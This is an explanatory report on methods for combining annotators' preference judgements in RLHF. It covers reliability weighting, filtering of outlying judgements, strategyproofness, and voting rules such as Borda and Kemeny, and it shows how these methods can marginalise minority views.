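Majority vote rejects Ana's judgement on all five of her pairs. By the third round her vote outweighs Ben's and Cleo's together, and the five labels change to hers. Her vote gains this weight because she agrees with Ben on 85 pairs and with Cleo on 70, while Ben and Cleo agree on only 65. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is nearly always right. However, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the approach "a popularity contest for labels" because its only evidence is agreement among annotators.

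The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates, with one row per true answer, so it can also describe someone who often marks a tie when one response is better. Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure can settle on an inferior solution if the first guess is poor.

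The simple version fits the votes equally well if every label is flipped and each annotator's accuracy is reversed, so that Ana is right 1.7% of the time. Starting from the majority label rules this out by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. On a question of taste, the same assumption makes the majority's preference count as correct.

### A minority view scored as error

Now suppose an annotator holds a minority view that matters on 20 of 100 comparisons. She disagrees with the final label on those 20 and agrees on the other 80. Her estimated reliability is therefore 0.80, which gives her vote a weight of 1.39. A majority annotator who makes two mistakes scores 0.98 and gets a weight of 3.89, so it takes three minority annotators to outvote one from the majority.

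This can leave the minority with less influence than a plain vote would. If 30% of the pool hold the minority view and panels of five are drawn at random, the minority fill at least three places, and so win a majority vote, on 16.3% of contested pairs. With the weights above, three minority annotators have a combined weight of 4.16 against 7.78 for the other two, so they lose. They need at least four places, which happens on 3.1% of contested pairs.

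The low weight also applies to the minority annotator's votes on the other 80 pairs, where her record is perfect. If one of those pairs compares two programs and only she spots a bug, her vote counts for about a third of a colleague's. If her view had mattered on 60 of the 100 pairs, her score would be 0.40 and her weight −0.41, so each of her votes would push the label away from the response she preferred.

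The scores come out this way because the model can only treat her dissent as error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, explains that methods in this family assume one hidden label per item and treat disagreement as noise around it. They also usually assume that annotators err independently. Three people who each erred on a random fifth of the pairs would all err together on about 0.8% of them, whereas three people with the same minority view on a fifth of the pairs would dissent together on 20%. The votes therefore contain evidence of a shared view, but a model with one accuracy per annotator can't represent it. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) warns that such methods risk marginalising viewpoints that are internally consistent.

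Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem, because the method counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two annotators who are each right 70% of the time always give the same answer, and a third, independent annotator is right 80% of the time. The first two have a combined weight of 1.69 against 1.39, so they always outvote the third, and the labels are right 70% of the time instead of the 80% that following the third would give. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who study language models used as judges, construct cases where every judge is more accurate than chance, yet the rule that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges are added, while the error rate of a rule that uses the correlations falls towards zero.

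A shared preference for length could have this effect among human annotators. If the majority label nearly always goes to the longer response, someone who picks the longer response without reading will score close to 100%. An annotator who always picks the better response will score only about 83% if the longer one is better in five pairs out of six.

### Relaxing the single truth

Some extensions of Dawid and Skene's method add a difficulty parameter for each item. Dissenting on an item that everyone tends to get wrong then lowers an annotator's estimated reliability less, so the minority annotator would be rated less harshly. But these models still assign one right answer to each pair and treat a contested pair as a difficult one.

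Other methods let reliability vary from pair to pair. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) models annotators by the probability that they flip the true preference. In one version, this probability depends on the two objects, so an annotator could be unreliable about tone but reliable about code. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability between 0 and 1. A comparison at 0.5 has no influence on training, and one below 0.5 counts as evidence for the opposite preference. Both methods are still designed to recover one true preference.

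*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead assumes one true answer per group of annotators. In this model, an annotator either reports their own group's true answer or "spams", answering from personal habit regardless of the item. If a group consistently dissents, the model treats its answer as a second true answer, but dissent scattered within a group still lowers the individual's estimated reliability.

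They tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items, each with two possible labels and five annotations. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, majority vote, the Dawid–Skene method and three of its relatives all became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while remaining accurate for the majority. This was unavoidable, since a single label can't match two opposite answers. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, and its estimates of individual competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a related method that assumes each item has one true answer. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a developer using the older methods could mistake good annotators who disagree systematically for poor ones.

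Smaller groups need more annotations per item. In a further simulation, five annotations per item were enough to recover the answers of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority would need more than 15. With only five, 59% of items would have no annotator from the 10% minority. On real politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on majority labels or raw ratings. On offensiveness ratings, there was no significant difference, possibly because the demographic groups did not differ systematically.

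The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids demographic categories by clustering annotators according to how much they agree with each other. Both approaches produce several labels per pair, and someone still has to decide which of them the language model should follow.

### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method treats each item separately. Preferences have more structure, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, uses this by adding annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Let η be the probability that an annotator agrees with the true preference. Then

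P(annotator prefers A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

where the probabilities on the right come from the scores of A and B. If A has a two-point lead, an annotator with η = 0.9 prefers A about 80% of the time, instead of the 88% in the ordinary model, and one with η = 0.1 does so about 20% of the time. With η = 0.5 the probability is 50% whatever the scores are, so that annotator's choices have no effect on them. Fitting the model means finding the scores and the values of η that together make the observed choices most probable.

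Because the scores connect different pairs, Crowd-BT can assess an annotator on pairs that nobody else judged. In one simulation, 100 annotators of mixed quality gave 4,000 judgements on 100 objects. With one judgement on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT put about 95% of object pairs in the right order, against 85% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With 20 judgements on each of 200 pairs, the figures were about 80% and 75%. In language model data, a response often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model would have to connect comparisons by giving similar responses similar scores.

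Chen and colleagues also asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read, and compared the resulting rankings of 491 documents with their known reading levels. At the best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly. The Bradley-Terry model scored 68.2% when fitted to every vote and 66.9% when fitted to majority labels. So nearly half of Crowd-BT's gain over majority voting came from keeping all the votes, not from weighting annotators.

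The method depends heavily on most annotators being better than chance. When simulated annotators were right only a third of the time on average, and the fitting started from the assumption that all of them were perfect, Crowd-BT converged on the reversed ranking and got 10.9% of the order right. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers raised the figure to 89.7%. Questions of taste have no known answers, so whoever chose the test pairs would be deciding which side counts as reliable.

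Other models multiply the difference between scores by a number for each annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that an annotator whose number is very small gives nearly random comparisons, so the model discounts them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this still reduces the differences between annotators to one number that stays the same in every context.

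### Crowd-PrefRL and the spectral method

Crowd-PrefRL is a framework for training robots and other agents on preferences from many people. It replaces the repeated rounds of estimation with a calculation from Parisi and colleagues. With votes coded as 1 and −1 and errors independent, the covariance between annotators i and j is

(2pᵢ − 1) × (2pⱼ − 1) × (1 − b²)

where p is an annotator's accuracy averaged over the two possible answers, and b is the difference between the shares of pairs on which A and B are truly better.

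If A and B are each better half of the time, b is 0. Ana, Ben and Cleo's agreement rates then give covariances of 0.70 for Ana and Ben, 0.40 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.30 for Ben and Cleo. Ana's term is √(0.70 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.97, so her accuracy is 98.3%, as before. For larger crowds, the annotators' terms are proportional to the entries in the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a list of numbers that summarises the matrix's main pattern.

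The spectral method uses these terms as weights. They approximate the log-odds weights well when accuracy is near 0.5, but are much smaller for very accurate annotators. One annotator with accuracy 0.9 now has a weight of 0.8, while five with accuracy 0.6 have 0.2 each, or 1.0 in total, so the five outvote the one.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested the method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging the movements of a simulated walking robot. Most individual error rates were between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of crowds, mostly by no more than four percentage points. The advantage grew as error rates became more varied. For a crowd where the gap was about four points, robots trained on the spectral labels also performed better in all three tasks. The benefit was small where the two sets of labels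 were about equally accurate.

Chhan and colleagues also report that the weights can be used to identify a minority without anyone labelling its members. They simulated 15 people judging a hopping robot, of whom 11 wanted it to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a weight of around zero separated the two groups. With 110 people in one group and 40 in the other, a clustering program found both groups from the weights alone. The researchers then combined the votes within each group, with errors of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority. Later in training, the robot had learned to do both at once, so the groups rarely disagreed and their weights no longer separated.

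This result is useful, but in the successful test, movements that did better on one aim tended to do slightly worse on the other, so the two groups would often have disagreed. A minority that dissents on only a fifth of comparisons would have a clearly positive weight, much like a careless annotator who is right 80% of the time. If the developer doesn't act on the discovery, a negative weight makes a minority member's votes count for the other side. Parisi and colleagues designed the method to resist a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth, and the calculation treats a sincere minority the same way. They also show that a cartel leaves a second pattern in the covariances, so the covariances contain the information needed to recognise a group.

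The calculation in Crowd-PrefRL requires every person to judge every pair. That is practical for a crowd of 15 but not for most language model datasets, where a few people from a large pool judge each pair. The experiments also used only simulated people.

### Where weighting beats a plain vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, labelled products. With five votes per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 94.4% of the labels, against 87.3% for majority vote and 88.1% for a simpler reliability-weighted vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the Dawid–Skene method's lead over majority vote fell to 3.0–3.5 percentage points, and the simpler weighted vote did no better than majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method's lead grew to 8.7–10.8 points when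 annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, which it can represent but simple vote counts cannot.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on real preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They applied the Dawid–Skene method to the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with A, B or a tie as the possible answers. They then trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting labels, using three methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. They compared the results with models trained on unweighted votes.

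The new procedure scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant, and lower in the other four. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref with Direct Preference Optimization, the best known of the three training methods, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Using the estimated labels without the extra weight for agreement gave 45.4%, so the labels account for more than half of that gain.

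However, the procedure also changes which pairs are used for training. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, up from 12% under the unweighted vote, and ties are excluded. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing doubtful pairs. When Huang and colleagues kept the unweighted labels but removed the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, the Arena-Hard score was 45.2%, almost the same as with the estimated labels alone. On AlpacaEval 2, a second benchmark, the advantage of the estimated labels was clearer, at 37.5% against 36.1% after adjusting for response length.

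The reliability scores are less well supported. MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, but the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as one person. They found consistent differences between positions, but improvements on that dataset can't show that the method had learned which annotators were reliable. Language models rather than annotators graded both benchmarks, as in the HelpSteer3-Preference tests.

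## Removing outlying judgements and annotators

Deleting an annotator's work has the same effect as giving their votes a weight of zero, and it needs no statistical model. Developers remove annotators or judgements at four points: when they choose whom to hire, while the annotators work, when they combine the judgements on one pair, and when they decide which pairs to keep. Removal at the hiring stage is the hardest to notice afterwards, because people who were never hired leave no dissenting votes in the data.

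### Hiring tests

OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, in 2022. It recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose among them with four tests. In the first two, candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI compared their judgements with those of its researchers. In the third, candidates answered delicate prompts, and OpenAI scored their answers from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive text. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. It aimed for 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs.

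An agreement test keeps out people who can't or won't do the work, but it can also reject careful people with different preferences while admitting careless ones. Suppose one candidate has the same preferences as the researchers but makes mistakes on 20% of comparisons, and so agrees with them 80% of the time. Another has the opposite preference on 30% of comparisons, perhaps because they like short answers, but makes mistakes on only 5%. That candidate agrees with the researchers 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. If the pass mark is between 68% and 80%, only the first candidate passes.

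The standard can also change. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A cautious annotator could easily match one set of priorities and not the other.

Developers can also select annotators by their qualifications. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience in software engineering for code prompts, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. A chemistry degree is evidence that an annotator will notice a wrong formula, whether or not they share the developer's taste in prose.

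### Monitoring during the work

About 1,000 people in the United States rated responses for HelpSteer2 through Scale AI. Every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI removed the ratings of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others.

Removing annotators for low agreement with their colleagues makes the remaining annotators who share their views more likely to fail the next check, even though their judgements haven't changed. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators hold one view and 20 hold another, the two views lead to different judgements on 30% of pairs, and nobody makes mistakes. A minority annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 76% of the time, and a majority annotator does so 94% of the time. If the developer removes ten of the minority, the rate falls to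 73% for the remaining ten and rises to 97% for the majority.

Annotators who know they can be removed for low agreement also have a reason to report what they expect others to choose. If they do this, measured agreement would rise without anyone's preferences changing, and no later analysis of the votes could recover the original views.

### Keeping the three closest judgements

HelpSteer3-Preference collects three to five judgements for each pair and keeps the three that are closest together. If those three differ by more than two points, it drops the pair. Otherwise, it rounds their average. It leaves out pairs whose average rounds to zero when training the reward model.

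If five annotators give the judgements −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2, the code for "response 1 is better". Two of the five annotators thought response 2 was better or much better, but the label does not show this. Other ways of combining the same five judgements give much weaker results, as shown in the middle column. In the right-hand column, one annotator has moved from "response 1 is slightly better" to "response 2 is slightly better", the neighbouring option on the scale.

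| Rule | −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −2, −2, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest three, averaged and rounded | −2 | 2 |
| Mean of all five | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Median (the middle value) | −1 | 1 |

One hesitant annotator changes the label from a clear win for response 1 to a clear win for response 2. The two means hardly change, and rounding either one would exclude the pair from training.

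Any three annotators who favour the same response always meet the two-point limit, because the scale runs only from 1 to 3 on each side. Three judgements that point in different directions can meet it only if they are all 1s and −1s, and these average to a third of a point and round to zero. A pair therefore reaches the reward model when at least three annotators favour the same response, however many others disagree. The exceptions are ties, where two different sets of three judgements are equally close. With five annotators, three always favour the same response, so the limit never removes a pair and the rule is majority voting, with the strength of the preference taken only from annotators in the majority.

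HelpSteer2 applies a related rule to its helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. If the first three ratings of a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings. They dropped a prompt if the ratings they kept for either response still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples.

HelpSteer2 lost about half of its annotations, and these two steps account for less than half of that loss. Each sample had an average of 3.41 annotators, so keeping three per sample and then dropping a tenth of the samples would remove only about 21% of annotations. Quality reviews presumably removed the rest, partly by excluding some annotators entirely.

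### Dropping whole pairs

Dropping contested pairs, like dropping ties, leaves the minority with a smaller share of the remaining labels, even though it seems fairer than recording a winner because neither side gets the label. Suppose 30% of the annotator pool prefer B-type stories, and three people drawn at random judge each pair. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rule, a pair enters training only if all three agree on the direction. All three choose A for 34.3% of pairs and B for 2.7%, and the other 63% drop out. B gets 7.3% of the remaining labels, compared with 21.6% under a majority vote of three.

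If the developer instead asks two more people about every split pair, B wins 16.3% of labels, the same as under a majority vote of five. This more than doubles the minority's share, mainly because the contested pairs stay in the data.

The reward model will still score the kinds of responses that the developer dropped. It has to generalise from the remaining pairs, which in this example favour A by more than twelve to one. The user who asks for a story gets a model trained on near-unanimous judgements, although the pool was split 70–30.

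Under the published rule, a single annotator can remove a pair by marking that neither response is valid, even if the other four have a clear preference. By contrast, a single outlying judgement about which response is better has no effect on the label.

### Agreement after filtering

Wang and colleagues attribute the weighted kappa of 0.890 in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying judgements and contested pairs. This removal alone could produce a kappa that high.

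Imagine that five annotators ignore the responses and each pick one of the six scores at random. Their kappa is 0. Now keep the three closest judgements on every pair. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the average squared difference between two judgements on the same pair with the difference expected by chance, which here means between judgements from unrelated pairs. After the filter, these averages are 1.04 and 9.07, so

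κ = 1 − 1.04 / 9.07 = 0.89

No pairs drop out, because every pair has five judgements. With three random annotators per pair, only 28% of pairs pass the two-point limit, and kappa among those pairs is 0.83.

Annotators choosing at random would also get a kappa of 0.89 after this filter, so that figure alone is not evidence of agreement. NVIDIA's annotators clearly did not choose at random, because a reward model trained on random labels would do no better than a coin toss.

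### The case for filtering

Some judgements should be removed because averaging them with careful ones makes the label worse. In one dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 91 and then 50 to a response that only repeated the user's message. Mistakes also distort the average. If four annotators give 2 and a fifth clicks −3 by mistake, the mean is 1, but averaging only the three judgements closest to each other gives the right answer, 2.

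Reward models trained on filtered data have also scored well. Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The same base model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, reached 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had newer responses from stronger models, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone. Wang and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench because top models had nearly reached its ceiling and its answers contained unintended clues. On two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, their best models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% and 73.7%, around ten points above the best earlier results.

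These tests mostly use questions with right answers. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The chat section of RM-Bench pairs a good response with a copy that contains an inserted error, sometimes only one word long. So the scores support filtering when the aim is to estimate a fact. They provide little evidence about filtering judgements of stories, tone or length, where the filter removes people who have made no mistake.

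Filtering also can't correct a habit that most annotators share. On RM-Bench, the reward model trained on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was long. The model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet annotators agreed more on the English parts, with kappas of about 0.90 against 0.86. This shows that high agreement doesn't protect against a bias towards length. It doesn't prove that higher agreement caused the bias, because different companies managed the two groups of annotators and the prompts came from different sources.

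### Comparing annotators with themselves

A careless annotator and a principled dissenter can agree with other people equally often, but the dissenter should be more consistent with their own judgements. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the paper on the different meanings of "helpful", develops this idea on two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, including the scores for "Hello" above. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains harm ratings from 0 to 100 by 100 people, who all rated the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately chosen to be borderline.

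Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They found at least one such pair for about 27% of the PRISM annotators they examined and 91% of those in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because the dataset has no repeated prompts and some of the "similar" pairs differ in ways that matter, such as whether a request about gaining a child's trust online concerns children under 12 or teenagers. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

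In PRISM, 44 cases involved the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. Such an answer might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. These are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators.

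To study what happens when inconsistent people are left out, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

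A ratio near 0 means someone rates all prompts on a theme alike, while one near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict their ratings.

People above the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average than people below it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the pool's average rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

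Removing inconsistent annotators would also change some majority labels. In the simulated five-member panels mentioned earlier, a prompt counted as harmful if most members rated it above 50. The paper's main text says filtering changed 18.6% of labels, but that figure appears to add the results of two separate filters. Keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11, which makes 28 in total, or 18.7%. The first filter, which is the one a developer would actually use, changed 11.3%. Some of those changes would probably happen with any random half of the pool, because many prompts are borderline.

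It is doubtful that the ratio measures unreliability. Li and colleagues built their prompts from sets of variants that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt about drugs without reading the details, while another reads them and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first has a ratio of 0 on that theme and the second has a much higher one, so the more attentive annotator would count as less consistent.

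This may also explain part of the link with permissiveness. Someone who thinks most questions about drugs are fine but a few are terrible will give more varied ratings within that theme than someone who objects to the whole subject. If so, the filter removes a view about harm. Li and colleagues found that such views differ systematically between people. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones, though individual traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

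Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict the ratio from demographic or psychological traits. They also found no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cutoff would be arbitrary. In their statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio and differences between people for about a ninth, which is a reason to examine the prompts before blaming the annotators. They leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

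Repeating actual items is a better test. One recommendation is to repeat 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15–20 repeats per person. Suppose a developer repeats 20 easy comparisons and requires the annotator to make the same choice both times on at least 15. Someone who clicks at random has a 2% chance of passing. Someone with a firm preference who slips 5% of the time has a 99% chance, even if they disagree with every colleague on every pair. The test would still miss a person who always picks the longer response without reading it, because that shortcut gives the same answer each time.

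### Medians and deliberate exaggeration

A developer can also limit the effect of outlying judgements without removing any annotators. Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of five numbers it is one in five, because one extreme value can move the mean any distance. For the median of five it is three in five, because two extreme values can't move the median beyond the range of the other three. As the sample grows, the breakdown point of the mean falls towards zero and that of the median approaches one half.

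A preference scale's endpoints limit how far one annotator can shift the mean. But someone who reports 3 when they mean −3 still shifts the mean of five judgements by 1.2 points, which is often enough to change the label.

The median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose four annotators give −2, −1, −1 and 2, and a fifth sincerely thinks response 2 is slightly better, a score of 1. If the fifth annotator reports 1, the mean is −0.2. If they report 3, the mean rises to 0.2, which is closer to what they want. The median is −1 either way. An annotator can move the median only by reporting a score on the other side of it, which never brings it closer to their own view. The economist Hervé Moulin studied the general conditions for this in 1980, the main one being that everyone prefers results nearer to their own position.

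For the same reason, the median does not reflect sincere strength of feeling. In the earlier example of a joke in a condolence message, suppose the two annotators who liked the joke slightly each report 1 and the one who found it hurtful reports −3. The median is 1, as it would be if the third annotator had objected only slightly. When annotators can choose only between A and B, the median is the majority vote.

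*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies exaggeration when the result is a trained model instead of a single label. Each annotator has their own reward function and can answer comparisons as if they had a different one. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a model they like better by doing this.

One of their proofs uses an example with two annotators, to which I have added feature names for clarity. Annotator 1 cares only about detail and annotator 2 only about warmth. Style A has 0.5 units of each, and style B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, A is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. If annotator 1 instead answers as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them,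 so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Annotator 1 then gains 0.25 units, while annotator 2 loses all 0.5 of theirs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that complete protection can greatly reduce welfare. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, or a fifth of it with five annotators. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may not include any that people like.

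Their alternative leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. If three annotators give warmth weights of −2, 0 and 1, the third can claim a weight of 100 without changing the median of 0. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. This guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for pairs such as detail and length.

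The work is theoretical, and current datasets would not suit the method well. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs with three to five judgements each from more than 6,400 people. That is roughly 20 to 30 judgements per person, which is very few for estimating a reward function. The proof that the method approaches the best average result also relies on the median weight being close to the mean, which isn't the case when a minority cares intensely about something that others don't notice. If 70% of annotators put no weight on plain wording and 30% put a weight of 5 on it, the mean is 1.5 but the median is 0. Training would then not reward plain wording at all, although no annotator objected to it.

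## Combining rankings of three or more responses

Developers can ask annotators to rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. This collects comparisons quickly, since ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often split the rankings back into pairs before training a reward model. But majority votes on separate pairs can contradict each other when there are three or more responses, so developers need a rule for merging the rankings.

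### Majority cycles

Suppose three annotators rank a red, a green and a blue response.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | red | blue | green |
| Annotator 2 | green | red | blue |
| Annotator 3 | blue | green | red |

Suppose three annotators rank three responses, and red beats blue by 2–1, blue beats green by 2–1, and green beats red by 2–1. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever response the developer puts first, there is another that two of the three annotators prefer. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons. A reward model can't represent the cycle, because scores that put red above blue and blue above green must also put red above green.

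If three annotators rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. Real rankings have more structure than random ones, but annotators often rank more than three options. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers rank four AI-generated images per prompt. There were nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, each with its own 80 prompts. Majority preferences contained a cycle on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. The difference from random was statistically significant for four of the nine criteria. In samples of the same size, the rate was 11% for a survey of sushi preferences and 15% for a collection of film ratings.

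If three designers share one ranking and two share another, every majority vote agrees with the three, and no cycle can occur however much the two groups disagree. A lack of cycles therefore doesn't show that nobody is regularly outvoted, and it doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the designers did not belong to factions with incompatible tastes. Each panel did have one designer who stood out. In one panel, that designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria, and in the other, on three of the four. Zhu and colleagues suggest weighting by agreement or a second round of annotation instead of excluding these designers.

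### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, set them out:

- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
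- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, wherever they put the other options.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose ranking always becomes the collective ranking.

The proof is short for a panel of three if the rule must also treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Independence then implies that every 2–1 split has the same kind of result. If the majority wins, the three rankings above produce a cycle, and if the minority wins, they produce the reverse cycle. The only other possibility is a tie. Suppose, then, that three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. A ties with B, and B ties with C, so A must tie with C. But all three annotators prefer A to C, so Pareto efficiency puts A above C. Arrow reached the same contradiction after replacing equal treatment with the weaker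 assumption that nobody is a dictator.

A reward model's scores amount to a ranking, so any method that always produces such scores from rankings of three or more responses must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions on some data, usually independence. Which conditions matter depends on the decision, so Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against the naive conclusion that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often a rule will violate a condition. It also doesn't apply to rules that compare how strongly different people feel, because it covers only rules based on the order of the options alone. Arrow's conditions, like May's, do not stop the same 40% of annotators from losing every vote.

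Annotation also differs from an election because each annotator sees only a few responses, while voters are usually assumed to rank every candidate. The reward model must then score responses that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig rewrite some of the classic conditions for this setting and find that others have no clear equivalent. For example, the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority win makes little sense when the aim is to score all possible responses. Voting rules therefore apply most directly when several people have ranked the same few responses.

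### Four rules on the same rankings

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Red beats green by 5–0, while blue beats both red and green by 3–2, so blue is the Condorcet winner. Here are four ways to merge the rankings:

- Borda count: with three options, each ranking gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6 and green gets 2 × 1 = 2. Red wins.
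- Copeland's rule: each option gets one point for every other option it beats by majority, and half a point for a tie. Blue gets 2, red gets 1 and green gets 0. Blue wins.
- Kemeny's rule: go through every possible order and count how many of the pairwise votes agree with it. The order blue, red, green agrees with 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 of the 15 votes. Red, blue, green agrees with 10 and red, green, blue with 9. The other three orders agree with 6 or fewer. Blue wins.
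- Ranked pairs: list the majority results from the widest margin to the narrowest, then accept each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Red goes above green, then blue above red and blue above green. Blue wins.

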